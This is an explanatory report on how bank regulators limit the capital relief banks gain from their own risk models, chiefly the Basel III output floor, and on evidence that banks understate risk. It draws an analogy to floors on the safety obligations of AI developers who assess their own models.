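# Limits on how far an AI developer's own risk assessment can reduce its safety obligations

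## Banks' risk models and AI developers' risk assessments

Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, and regulators let some banks use their own risk models to calculate how much. A higher risk estimate increases that amount, so these banks benefit from low estimates. Developers of advanced AI are starting to face a similar incentive, since their own tests of a new model can help decide which safeguards they must provide. International bank rules limit how much a bank can gain from its own estimate, which raises the question of whether AI rules should do the same.

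### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' investments and the profits the bank has kept. A bank with €100 of loans might have €92 of deposits and €8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the bank's capital falls to €3 and depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay €10, the remaining €90 of loans is not enough to cover the deposits, and the bank is insolvent.

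*Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, 2026) explains that supervisors require banks to hold more capital than they otherwise would so that shareholders, rather than depositors and other creditors, absorb unexpected losses in all but very unlikely cases.

The amount of capital a bank needs depends on what it owns. Loans of the same size to a sound government and a struggling airline can carry very different risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international capital standards, which its members put into their own law. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that each asset gets a risk weight, a percentage that indicates how risky it is to hold. Multiplying each asset's value by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets,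 or RWA. The total covers credit risk (borrowers who do not repay), market risk (falling prices of securities and other traded assets) and operational risk (fraud, fines, failed systems). Credit risk makes up the bulk of the total at most banks.

Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, banks must hold total capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets (RWA) at all times. More than half of that minimum must be the highest-quality capital, such as common shares and retained profits. Further buffers apply on top of the minimum.

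Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a manufacturer that has yearly sales of €200 million and no credit rating. The regulator's risk weight for such a company is 100%, so the loan adds €10 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets and €800,000 to its minimum capital. Depositors and other lenders to the bank can supply the remaining €9.2 million.

### Two ways to weigh a loan

That 100% comes from the standardised approach, a fixed method set by the regulator that doesn't require a bank to have its own model. Most banks worldwide use it for credit risk. In countries that allow the use of rating agencies, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* gives loans to companies a weight of 20% for the best ratings, 50% for ratings around A, 75% around BBB, 100% around BB and 150% below that. Unrated companies get 100%, with an exception for small and medium-sized ones. The bank must still examine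 each borrower. If it finds more risk than the agency's rating implies, it must use a higher weight, which raises its capital requirement, but its own analysis can never justify a lower weight.

An internal model lets that judgement work in both directions. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (the letters stand for "internal ratings-based") allows a bank with its supervisor's approval to rely on its own estimates of the components of a loan's risk. Three of them matter most here:

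- Probability of default (PD) is the average share of borrowers of a given quality who default within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the money owed that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted, after selling any collateral.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that moment, including credit it had not yet drawn.

Multiplying PD, LGD and EAD gives the bank's expected loss in an average year. With a PD of 0.5%, an LGD of 40% and an EAD of €10 million, the manufacturer's loan has an expected loss of €20,000. Banks cover expected losses through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside, and they hold capital for the larger losses of bad years.

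The bank has to use the Basel Committee's formula to get from the average year to the bad one. The Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the steps. The formula first converts the average PD into a default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. For a PD of 0.5%, that rate is about 9.8%. At an LGD of 40%, the bank would lose 3.9% of the loan in such a year. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.2% leaves 3.7%, and an adjustment for the length of the loan, here two and a half years, raises this to just under 5%, or roughly €495,000. Dividing that percentage by the 8% minimum gives a risk weight of about 62%.

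The bank therefore supplies the inputs to the regulator's formula. The result depends heavily on those inputs, as the illustrative risk weights in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* show. The table applies these weights to the manufacturer's loan, keeping LGD at 40% and changing only the PD.

| Bank's estimate of PD | Risk weight | Minimum capital | Against the standardised €800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
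| 0.25% | 43.97% | €351,760 | 56% lower |
| 0.5% | 61.88% | €495,040 | 38% lower |
| 1% | 82.06% | €656,480 | 18% lower |
| 2% | 102.09% | €816,720 | 2% higher |

The table also illustrates the main argument for internal models. The standardised approach treats all four borrowers alike because none has a rating, although the last is eight times as likely to default as the first. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), known as Basel II, first allowed banks to use their own estimates in calculating capital requirements for credit risk. The Committee wanted requirements that followed risk much more closely. It also expected the new rules to push banks towards better risk management, and counted this among their major benefits. A bank that has to estimate default probabilities for its capital requirement must collect the records,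 build the rating system and employ people who understand it.

The Committee wanted banks to make that investment, so it aimed to give them incentives to adopt the more advanced methods while keeping the overall level of capital in the banking system broadly unchanged. The natural incentive is a lower capital requirement. From the beginning, the plan therefore included some reduction for banks that measured their risks well, so a model that yields less than the standardised figure is not by itself evidence that the bank has done anything wrong.

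### Approval and the conflict of interest

Before a bank may use its own figures, it must show its supervisor that it meets the conditions in a separate chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, and it must keep showing this for as long as it uses the model. The bank has to satisfy the supervisor that the model predicts well and that using it will not distort the capital requirement. It needs at least three years' experience with a rating system that broadly meets the conditions. The people who assign or approve a company's rating must not stand to benefit directly from the loan. The bank must be more cautious where it has little data, and it may not move borrowers from one rating system to another to lower its capital requirement.

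One condition is that the bank must use the same ratings and estimates when it approves loans and manages risk. A system that exists only to produce regulatory figures does not qualify. A bank that understated its borrowers' risk would therefore also mislead its own loan officers, which gives it some reason to keep the estimates accurate. The safeguard is imperfect because the rules let a bank use somewhat different estimates for different purposes if it documents and justifies the differences.

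A country can also decline to let its banks use internal models at all, and it still complies with the Basel standards if it offers only the standardised approach. Banks need their supervisor's permission to use internal models, and without it they must use the standardised approach.

Checking banks' models takes supervisors a lot of work. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. Banks' own requests for approval of new models or material changes prompted more than nine in ten of them. Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has let banks start using most material changes to their credit risk models soon after they submit a complete application, before any inspection. But if a change would reduce a bank's risk weights, the bank must keep them at 98% or more of their current level until the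 ECB has examined the model on site. A bank whose new model would cut its weights by 20% can therefore cut them by only 2% at first. This limit lets the ECB postpone the inspection without accepting the whole reduction on the basis of the bank's own assessment.

So much checking is needed because banks have a conflict of interest. The Basel Committee wrote in 2005 that holding less capital frees a bank's resources for profitable investment. A bank with an internal model can hold less capital either by lending more safely or by lowering its risk estimates. In the table above, halving the PD from 0.5% to 0.25% reduces the capital held against a single loan by €143,280, or 29%, even though the loan itself has not changed.

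The error would also take time to detect. Assuming for simplicity that borrowers default independently, a bank with 200 borrowers like the manufacturer has about a 61% chance of a year without defaults if the true PD is 0.25%, and about a 37% chance if it is 0.5%. A supervisor can learn very little from one clean year about which estimate was right, and less from several clean years than it might seem, because companies tend to default together in recessions. Between the two estimates, an honest analyst can still settle on the figure the bank prefers, for instance by giving old recessions a little less weight.

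The Basel Committee acknowledged in 2017 that banks using internal models have incentives to minimise their risk weights, and it cited studies that found larger differences in risk-weighted assets (RWA) between banks than their portfolios could explain. It also judged that some assets, including those that rarely default, cannot be modelled reliably. It withdrew internal models for shareholdings and operational risk, and stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for loans to large companies and other banks. For the remaining models it added the output floor, which keeps a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of the figure calculated under the standardised approaches. Dzezulskis and colleagues describe that floor as a safeguard against models that misestimate risk. It works even when the supervisor has approved a model without noticing its flaws.

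### The AI counterpart

An AI developer also measures the risk of its own product. Before releasing a model, it can test, for example, whether the model helps users break into computer systems or make weapons, and then judge how dangerous a release would be and which precautions are needed. Where the law bases the developer's duties on that judgement, the developer helps decide what those duties are.

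*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable AI systems, assumes that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. A bank supervisor would recognise both problems. If these assumptions hold, the regulator needs the developer's knowledge but has grounds to distrust the conclusions the developer draws from it.

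Suppose a hypothetical law requires four things of anyone who releases a highly capable model: tests by an outside evaluator before release, strong protection against theft of the model, monitoring of users for attempts to make biological weapons, and prompt reports of serious incidents. A developer may drop the first three if it can show that its model gives no real help to someone trying to build such a weapon. One developer runs its own tests, concludes that its model gives no real help, and continues only the incident reports. The table compares this case with the manufacturer's loan, using the bank's PD estimate of 0.5%.

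| Term | Meaning | Bank loan | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default obligations | The duties of a firm that offers no self-assessment, or whose self-assessment the regulator does not accept | €800,000 of capital | All four safeguards |
| Self-assessment | The firm's own estimate of the risk it poses, which helps to decide its obligations | PD of 0.5%, LGD of 40% | The developer's tests and its conclusion from them |
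| Relief | The gap between the default obligations and the lighter ones that the self-assessment would justify | €304,960 of capital | Three safeguards |
| Floor | A rule that obligations may not fall below a set share or part of the default, whatever the self-assessment | For instance, never less than a set share of the €800,000 | For instance, monitoring of users in every case |

A floor limits only how far a self-assessment can reduce a developer's obligations. If the developer's tests had gone badly, it would owe all four safeguards with or without a floor, just as a floor has no effect on a bank that puts the manufacturer's probability of default at 2%. Above the floor, the self-assessment can still reduce obligations, so in the example a developer with good results would not need the outside tests or the costly protection against theft.

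The parallel is weaker for the default requirements. A bank regulator can set a floor as a percentage of the standardised requirement because the standardised approach produces a number for every loan. AI regulators have nothing so definite. Schuett and colleagues recommend that they begin mostly with broad principles, such as that advanced systems should be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new. A floor based on such a principle would be hard to apply, since nobody could say what part of "safe" a developer had left out. The floor needs at least a few duties specific enough for a regulator to check whether a developer has met them.

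For AI rules that do contain such duties, the questions are whether to set a floor and how high to set it. If regulators could spot every assessment that came out too low, a floor would burden only the developers that had measured their risk correctly, so the case for one depends on how often firms understate their risk and how often anyone catches them. With a floor at the full default, a careful assessment could not lighten a developer's duties, while a very low floor would leave nearly all the relief in place, along with the temptation to understate risk.

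## How the Basel III output floor is calculated

The Basel Committee set its own floor between those two extremes, at 72.5% of the standardised figure. A bank with internal models has to calculate its risk-weighted assets (RWA) twice, once with the methods it normally uses and once with standardised approaches only. The rule in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* then comes down to one line:

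RWA = max(M, f × S)

Here M is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) calculated with its approved methods, S is its RWA calculated with standardised approaches only, and f is the floor level, which reaches its full 72.5% in 2028 under the Committee's timetable. The bank must use the higher of M and f × S. At the full floor level, a bank uses M if M is 80% of S, but must use 72.5% of S if M is only 60% of S.

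### What goes into the two totals

M usually combines modelled and standardised figures, in proportions that differ from bank to bank. Banks may no longer model operational risk, so that part of M always comes from a standardised approach. Many banks also have approved models for only some kinds of loans and use a standardised approach for the rest.

S must contain no results from the bank's own models. The Committee bars five methods from it:

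- the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach to credit risk, and with it the bank's own estimates of default and loss
- the version of that approach for securitisations, which are bundles of loans turned into tradable securities
- the internal models approach for market risk
- the value-at-risk (VaR) models approach, one way of estimating how much a trading partner could owe the bank if it defaulted
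- the internal models method, another way of estimating that amount, used mainly for derivatives.

The bar also covers indirect use of a bank's models. For example, if a bank owns shares in an investment fund and calculates the risk of the fund's assets one by one, it must use standardised credit risk weights for those assets when calculating S. Without this condition, a bank could still use its models in the comparison through any rule that refers to another rule.

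Banks must also publish their standardised RWA, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). Investors can then compare M with S to see how much a bank's models lower its RWA, even when the floor doesn't bind.

### The Committee's example

The rulebook includes a small worked example. The figures have no units, but they could be billions of euros.

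| Part of the bank | M | S | M as a share of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, asset class A | 45 | 80 | 56% |
| Credit risk, asset class B | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| Credit risk, asset class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Total | 76 | 140 | 54% |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. Since this is more than 76, the bank must use 101.5. At the 8% minimum, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, an increase of about a third. Without any models it would need 11.2, so the floor limits the reduction from using models to 3.08 instead of 5.12.

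Once the floor binds, M no longer affects the result. The bank in the example could raise its estimate for asset class A from 45 to 60, or lower it to 30, and its RWA would still be 101.5. (During the phase-in, a supervisor may limit the increase caused by the floor to 25% of M, which would give this bank 95.)

The floor applies to RWA, the denominator of every risk-based capital ratio, so it affects more than the 8% minimum. Suppose the bank has capital of 10, all of the highest quality. Its ratio is 13.2% when measured against M and 9.9% when measured against the floored figure. The bank still meets the 8% minimum but falls short of the 10.5% it needs once the standard 2.5% buffer is added.

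National versions of the calculation can be more complicated. OSFI's *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note*, published by Canada's bank supervisor in 2024, applies the full 72.5% to the country's six largest banks. M was between 65% and 70% of S at all six, so the floor would bind at all of them under the simple formula, but it binds at only five under OSFI's calculation.

The exception is Toronto-Dominion Bank, with an M of C$603 billion and an S of C$865 billion. Under the simple formula, its floor would be C$627 billion, which would add C$24 billion to its RWA. But before OSFI compares the two totals, it subtracts the provisions banks have already set aside for expected loan losses, multiplied by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%) to convert them from capital into RWA. Toronto-Dominion had about C$6 billion of provisions on the standardised side and C$1 billion on the model side, which reduces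 S to C$790 billion and M to C$590.5 billion. The floor is then 72.5% of C$790 billion, or about C$573 billion. This is below M, so the floor adds nothing to the bank's RWA.

At the other five banks, the floor would add about C$85 billion to RWA in total. It would affect the Bank of Nova Scotia most, lowering its ratio of highest-quality capital to RWA by 0.86 percentage points. Whether a floor binds can therefore depend on technical details that seem minor, so a comparison of two countries' floors should include those details as well as the percentages.

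### One floor for the whole bank or several

The output floor is an aggregate floor, so the bank compares only the totals. The Committee could instead have set a floor for each risk or asset class. The next table shows the same bank with the 72.5% applied to each line separately.

| Part of the bank | M | 72.5% of S | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset class A | 45 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Asset class B | 5 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
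| Asset class C (not modelled) | 12 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Market risk | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Total | 76 | 101.5 | 108.1 |

With a floor on each line, the bank's RWA are 108.1 instead of 101.5. With separate floors on credit, market and operational risk, but no division into asset classes, they are 104.8. Credit risk has an M of 62 and a floor of 89.9, so it counts as 89.9, and market and operational risk add 2.9 and 12. Splitting a floor into finer parts can never lower the total, because a part above its own floor can no longer offset one below it.

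All of the difference in this example comes from the parts that the bank doesn't model. Operational risk contributes 12 to both M and S. The aggregate floor requires only 72.5% of that 12, or 8.7, so the surplus of 3.3 counts towards the floor for the rest of the bank. Asset class C produces another surplus of 3.3. A separate floor for operational risk removes the first surplus and raises the total from 101.5 to 104.8, and adding one for asset class C removes the second and raises the total to 108.1.

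This surplus, or slack, means that the effective floor on the modelled parts is lower than 72.5%. If U is the unmodelled amount, the bank's models can reduce the rest to the following share of its standardised value before the floor binds:

(f × S − U) ÷ (S − U)

In the example U is 24, so the share is 77.5 ÷ 116, or 66.8%. The more of its business a bank leaves unmodelled, the lower this share becomes. If half of S is unmodelled, the models can reduce the other half to as little as 45% of its standardised value. If 72.5% or more of S is unmodelled, the floor can't bind, even if the modelled risk of everything else is zero.

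For a typical large bank, operational risk creates modest slack. In the speech *Bank capital*, Coen (2016), then secretary general of the Basel Committee, put operational risk at about 15% of banks' minimum capital requirements on average and credit risk at about three quarters. If operational risk also made up 15% of S and the bank modelled everything else, the effective floor on the modelled part would be 67.6%. The effective floor would be lower if the bank also had large loan portfolios that it didn't model.

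AI rules could have the same problem. In the hypothetical law described earlier, a developer must report serious incidents whatever its tests show. A floor that required at least one of the four safeguards would have no effect, because the incident reports would always satisfy it.

Slack can also come from cautious modelling. Suppose the bank's estimate for asset class A were 70.5 instead of 45, with everything else unchanged. M would then be 101.5, so the aggregate floor would add nothing, even though the bank would still put the risk of asset class B at 16% of its standardised value. Applying a floor to each line would give 120.6. An aggregate floor can therefore leave a severe underestimate in one portfolio uncorrected if the bank's other estimates are high enough.

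The same arithmetic applies to banking groups. If the bank in the example held asset class C in a separate subsidiary and each company had to meet the floor on its own, their combined RWA would be 104.8, leaving aside any operational risk in the subsidiary. If the floor applied only to the group as a whole, the total would be 101.5. The ECB has argued for applying the floor only at the highest level of a group, so that it remains a simple limit on how far internal models can reduce capital requirements and avoids unwanted side effects.

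### Why the Committee chose the aggregate form

The Basel Committee consulted on several designs, including separate floors for classes of exposure, such as mortgages, and for types of risk, such as credit and market risk (Coen, 2017, *Regulatory equivalence and the global regulatory system*). It chose the aggregate floor because it was the simplest. The trade news site Risk.net reported that this choice would give banks more flexibility in using internal models (*Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor*).

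Simplicity helps when dozens of countries have to write the same rule into law. Another reason to apply the floor to a bank's total RWA is that standardised weights are rough. Asset class B, for example, might consist of unusually safe loans that receive a weight meant for average ones. Its low M would then be correct, but a separate floor would raise its RWA from 5 to 23.2. Across a whole bank, some standardised weights will be too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels out and the total is a more reliable benchmark than the figure for any single asset class.

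That argument is weaker for a bank that specialises in one kind of loan, because the bank has few other assets to offset an error in the standardised weight. The argument also does not address a supervisor's concern about one portfolio. The choice between the two forms depends on whether it is worse to override an accurate model in one asset class or to let cautious estimates in other classes hide a bad one.

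### Which errors the output floor catches

In 2017, Coen gave two reasons why a bank's models may understate risk. The bank's historical data may contain no period of severe stress, and the bank has an incentive to underestimate its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The output floor limits the effect of both without requiring the supervisor to work out which one is present.

OSFI also cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a recent source of poor data. Governments gave households and businesses so much financial support that fewer of them defaulted than otherwise would have. A model built on data from those years, without adjustment, will underestimate defaults in a recession without such support. An honest bank can make this mistake, and its competitors are likely to make it at the same time because they have data from the same years.

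A binding floor also makes capital requirements steadier because it ties them to the standardised figure. Estimates based on recent losses fall in good years and rise in bad ones, so a bank may need more capital just when it is hardest to raise. In OSFI's stylised example of a mortgage portfolio, the modelled risk weight moves between 14% and just over 20% during an economic cycle, while the standardised weight stays at 20%.

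The floor corrects only the part of an error that takes M below 72.5% of S. Suppose an accurate model of the bank in the Committee's example would give an RWA of 130. If the bank reports 76, the floor raises its RWA to 101.5, which corrects a little under half of the error. If it reports 105, the floor has no effect. If 76 was accurate, the bank still has to use 101.5, because the calculation does not depend on how careful the bank was.

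The floor also cannot correct a mistake in the standardised approaches. If the regulator's weight for an asset is far too low, S will be too low, and so will the floor, which is 72.5% of S.

### Input floors, the leverage ratio and capital add-ons

The Committee meant the output floor to work alongside the other parts of the reform. Coen told bankers in 2016 that these parts involved trade-offs. For instance, the more the rules relied on standardised approaches, the less they needed to rely on floors for models' inputs and outputs.

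An input floor sets a minimum for a figure that the bank enters into the formula. According to the Basel Committee, the 2017 reforms set minimum levels for the probability of default (PD) and other inputs wherever the IRB approach remains available. *Output floor*, a guide by the consultancy EY, lists the other inputs as loss given default and exposure at default.

Input floors matter most where a bank has seen few or no defaults. If no borrower in a group has ever defaulted, the bank's records could support a probability of default (PD) close to zero, and the formula would then require almost no capital. A minimum PD prevents this, and it applies loan by loan or group by group, so a bank can't offset an implausibly low estimate in one portfolio with cautious estimates in another.

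An input floor has no effect on estimates that are wrong but plausible. With a hypothetical minimum PD of 0.25% and a loss given default of 40%, capital for the €10 million loan to the manufacturer can't fall below €351,760. But if the true PD is 1%, the bank should hold €656,480, and it can comply with the input floor by entering 0.25% and holding little more than half of that. An output floor applied to this loan alone would require €580,000 (72.5% of the standardised €800,000), which is much closer to the right amount.

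The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. The Basel Committee requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, including commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Only Tier 1 capital counts, which excludes lower-quality items such as subordinated debt. The €10 million loan requires €300,000 of capital under this rule whatever the manufacturer's PD, and so does €10 million of government bonds.

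The leverage ratio requires more Tier 1 capital than the risk-based minimum of 6% of RWA whenever a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. If the bank in the Committee's example had total exposures of 180, the leverage ratio would require 5.4 of Tier 1 capital, which is more than the 4.56 required using its own models but less than the 6.09 required after the output floor. If its exposures were above 203, the leverage ratio would require more than the floored minimum.

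The leverage ratio therefore protects against cases where the models and the standardised approach are both wrong, for example because regulators and banks both assumed that some asset was nearly riskless. But it does not account for differences in risk. A bank could sell its government bonds, lend the money to struggling airlines and still have the same leverage ratio. The output floor would rise, because S rises with the risk weights of the new loans.

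Supervisors can also impose a capital add-on, an extra requirement for one bank, under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules. An add-on can address a problem that no general formula covers, such as a heavy concentration of loans in one town, and the supervisor can set its size to match the weakness. But someone has to find the weakness first, which the output floor doesn't require.

The output floor can overlap with a supervisor's add-on. A supervisor may have already set an add-on because it distrusts a bank's model, and the floor then raises the bank's RWA for the same reason. If the add-on is a percentage of RWA, it also grows without any new finding about the bank. In the Committee's example, a 2% add-on would rise from 1.52 to 2.03. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) recommends fixing this overlap rather than weakening the floor. That seems better because the supervisor can adjust a single bank's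 add-on, while a lower floor would reduce requirements for every bank the current floor binds.

### The earlier floors under Basel II

The Basel III floor replaced an older one. When Basel II introduced internal models for credit risk, the Committee added a floor to limit how quickly capital could fall. This floor was a percentage of the requirement under Basel I, the simpler accord of 1988. Risk.net reported in *UK bankers fear capital floors higher under latest Basel II plans* that, during the negotiations, the Committee proposed 90% in the first year and 80% in the second, and said it was prepared to keep the floor longer if problems emerged.

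Bahrain's central bank, for example, applied such a floor to banks that estimated the probability of default (PD) themselves and took the other inputs from the regulator (CBB, 2008). The floor, set as a share of the capital requirement under the central bank's earlier rules, was 95% in 2008, 90% in 2009 and 80% in 2010. A schedule like this protects against a sudden drop in capital when banks first switch to new models, before anyone has had time to find the models' flaws.

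In July 2009, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee (2009) agreed to extend the Basel I floors beyond the end of that year. Coen says it reaffirmed the level at 80%.

The old 80% floor and the new 72.5% floor can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different requirements. Basel I gave all ordinary company loans a risk weight of 100%, however risky the borrower. If applied to each loan separately, an 80% floor therefore means a weight of at least 80% for every company. Basel III's standardised approach gives the best-rated companies a weight of 20% and the worst-rated 150%, so a 72.5% floor means at least 14.5% for the best-rated and about 109% for the worst-rated. The old floor was much tighter for a bank that lent to the safest companies and looser for one that lent to the riskiest, where an optimistic model could do the most damage.

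Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, has twice changed the figure it uses to calculate its floor. From 2008 to 2018, the floor was 90% of the Basel I figure. It was then 70% to 75% of a figure that used Basel II for credit risk and Basel I for market risk, and left out operational risk. The Basel III version was the first to use up-to-date rules for all three risks.

Countries also disagreed about what the old floor applied to. Risk.net's *Focus on Basel output floor calibration misses the point* explains that the international rule set a floor on RWA, while European regulators turned it into a floor on the amount of capital. The difference matters for a bank that holds more than the minimum. In the Committee's example, a floor on capital would require 8.12 of capital, so a bank with 10 would pass and still report a ratio of 13.2%. Under a floor on RWA, the same bank has to report 9.9% and hold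 larger buffers. The Basel Committee said it was replacing the old floor partly because of such differences in interpretation and partly because many banks and countries no longer used Basel I.

### Doing without internal models

A country that allows only standardised approaches, as the Basel standards permit, does not need an output floor because M and S are the same. The bank in the example then has RWA of 140 and a minimum of 11.2, as it would with a floor level of 100%. Countries may also choose something in between, because the Basel standards are minimums that, as Coen notes, each country is free to exceed.

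If regulators bar banks from using their own models to calculate capital requirements, those models can't cause underestimates, and supervisors no longer have to inspect them for that purpose. But the requirements also no longer reflect what a bank knows about its borrowers beyond the regulator's categories, and any error in the regulator's risk weights directly affects the requirements.

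## Evidence that firms understate their own risk

The case for limiting banks' use of their own models depends on how wrong their estimates are and whether the errors favour the banks. Two banks can disagree about a borrower in good faith because their records cover different years or their analysts judge the same accounts differently. Such errors should make some estimates too high and others too low. If the wish to hold less capital influences the estimates, they should be too low, especially at the banks that gain most from a low figure.

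### Several banks rating the same borrower

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 large international banks' estimates of credit risk for the same set of governments, banks and companies. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how likely they were to default and how much a lender would lose if they did. For the most extreme banks, these differences could turn a capital ratio of 10% into a reported 8% or 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

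These outliers lay on both sides, as they would if the banks honestly disagreed. The banks agreed most about companies and least about governments, which rarely default. The Committee also examined data from more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in what they owned.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely different risk estimates for the same loans, but only a few set default probabilities that were systematically high or low. Some of this disagreement seems to reflect real uncertainty about the borrower. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that new loans carry higher interest rates when lenders' risk estimates for them differ more, even after controlling for the risk characteristics of the borrower and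 the loan.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, investigated which banks give the low estimates. They used the estimates that US supervisors collect every quarter from each lender in a syndicated loan, which is a large loan that several banks share. The sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD) with the median of the reporting banks. One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it.

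Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower probabilities of default (PDs), by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point by which their Tier 1 capital ratio was lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was about one percentage point. For a typical loan in the sample, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from 90% to 75%. Because low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, arithmetic alone would produce the opposite pattern, with lower estimates at banks with higher ratios.

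Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- Poor modelling would make a bank's estimates less accurate, but not consistently low.
- A bold bank might hold little capital and also take a rosy view of its borrowers. But the pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself at other times.
- A choosy bank might join only the loans it considers safer than other lenders do. But the link was even stronger for new loans at the banks that had arranged them, which have fees and a client relationship to protect and so are unlikely to pick loans this way.

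The link was also stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. Estimates made by banks short of capital explained less of the interest those banks charged, which suggests that the banks set prices using information they left out of their estimates.

The median is only the middle of the banks' own estimates, so this method would not show it if all 15 banks understated their risk.

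### Estimates that affect capital and estimates that do not

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether banks as a group are too optimistic by comparing their risk estimates with actual defaults in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use internal models, which supervisors approved one portfolio at a time over several years. During that period, each of these banks reported default probabilities for company loans in both approved and unapproved portfolios, but a lower estimate could reduce its capital requirement only in an approved portfolio.

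From 2008 to 2012, estimated probabilities of default (PDs) in the approved portfolios were below the actual default rate every year. They averaged 1.8%, while yearly default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. In the portfolios still awaiting approval, PDs averaged 2.6% and default rates ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. A recession can cause underestimates in both groups, so it does not explain why they appeared only where the estimates lowered capital requirements.

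Borrowers in the approved portfolios might have differed from the others, so Behn and colleagues also compared the PDs that different banks estimated for the same company in the same year. PDs from approved models, which affected required capital, were 22% to 29% lower than PDs from models still awaiting approval, which did not. For an unsecured loan with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

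Banks also charged higher interest on the loans in approved portfolios, even to the same company in the same year. They seem to have known about risk that their estimates left out. This evidence is weaker because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

The understatement was proportionally largest for the borrowers that looked safest. The table divides the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD and shows the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending.

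| Reported PD | Actual default rate ÷ reported PD | Capital using reported PD | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The loans that looked safest account for €24.4 billion of that increase.

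The 76% probably overstates the bias, because even if a bank's errors were random, a group of loans selected for low PDs would contain many whose PD was low by mistake. But random errors alone don't explain the pattern. They would also have made PDs too high in the riskiest group, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too. The comparison of estimates for the same company avoids this selection problem and points to a smaller shortfall, of 12.5% to 17.5% at the median PD.

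Banks also understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital estimated lower probabilities of default, as did banks that depended more on lending income. At banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the bias disappeared and even reversed. Larger banks understated risk less than smaller ones, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

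Banks can understate risk without committing fraud, and Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about fraud. They found no significant fall in the PDs of existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But the PDs for loans made in the first 12 months after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the PDs for loans made in the 12 months before it. A possible explanation is that ratings depend partly on judgements that are hard to verify, such as how good a company's managers are. When a low-risk rating lets a bank hold less capital, the bank has less reason to record its doubts, and the approved model then works with more optimistic inputs.

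Plosser and Santos found that low capital had the strongest effect for risky borrowers, whereas Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe ones. Both papers attribute their result to the shape of the Basel formula, which rises steeply at low probabilities of default (PDs) and then flattens. A small cut in the PD saves the most capital on a safe borrower, but the bank must make a larger cut to save as much on a risky one. The results are compatible, because Plosser and Santos measured the gap in percentage points and Behn and colleagues measured it mainly in proportion to the PD. Still, the same explanation would fit either pattern, so finding one of them is weak evidence for it. The evidence on banks' capital is more persuasive, because both papers found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates.

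### Trading losses and balance sheets

Trading desks allow a quicker test, because a bank learns every day how much it has lost. A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) figure estimates the daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and each larger loss counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky the bank's trades are.

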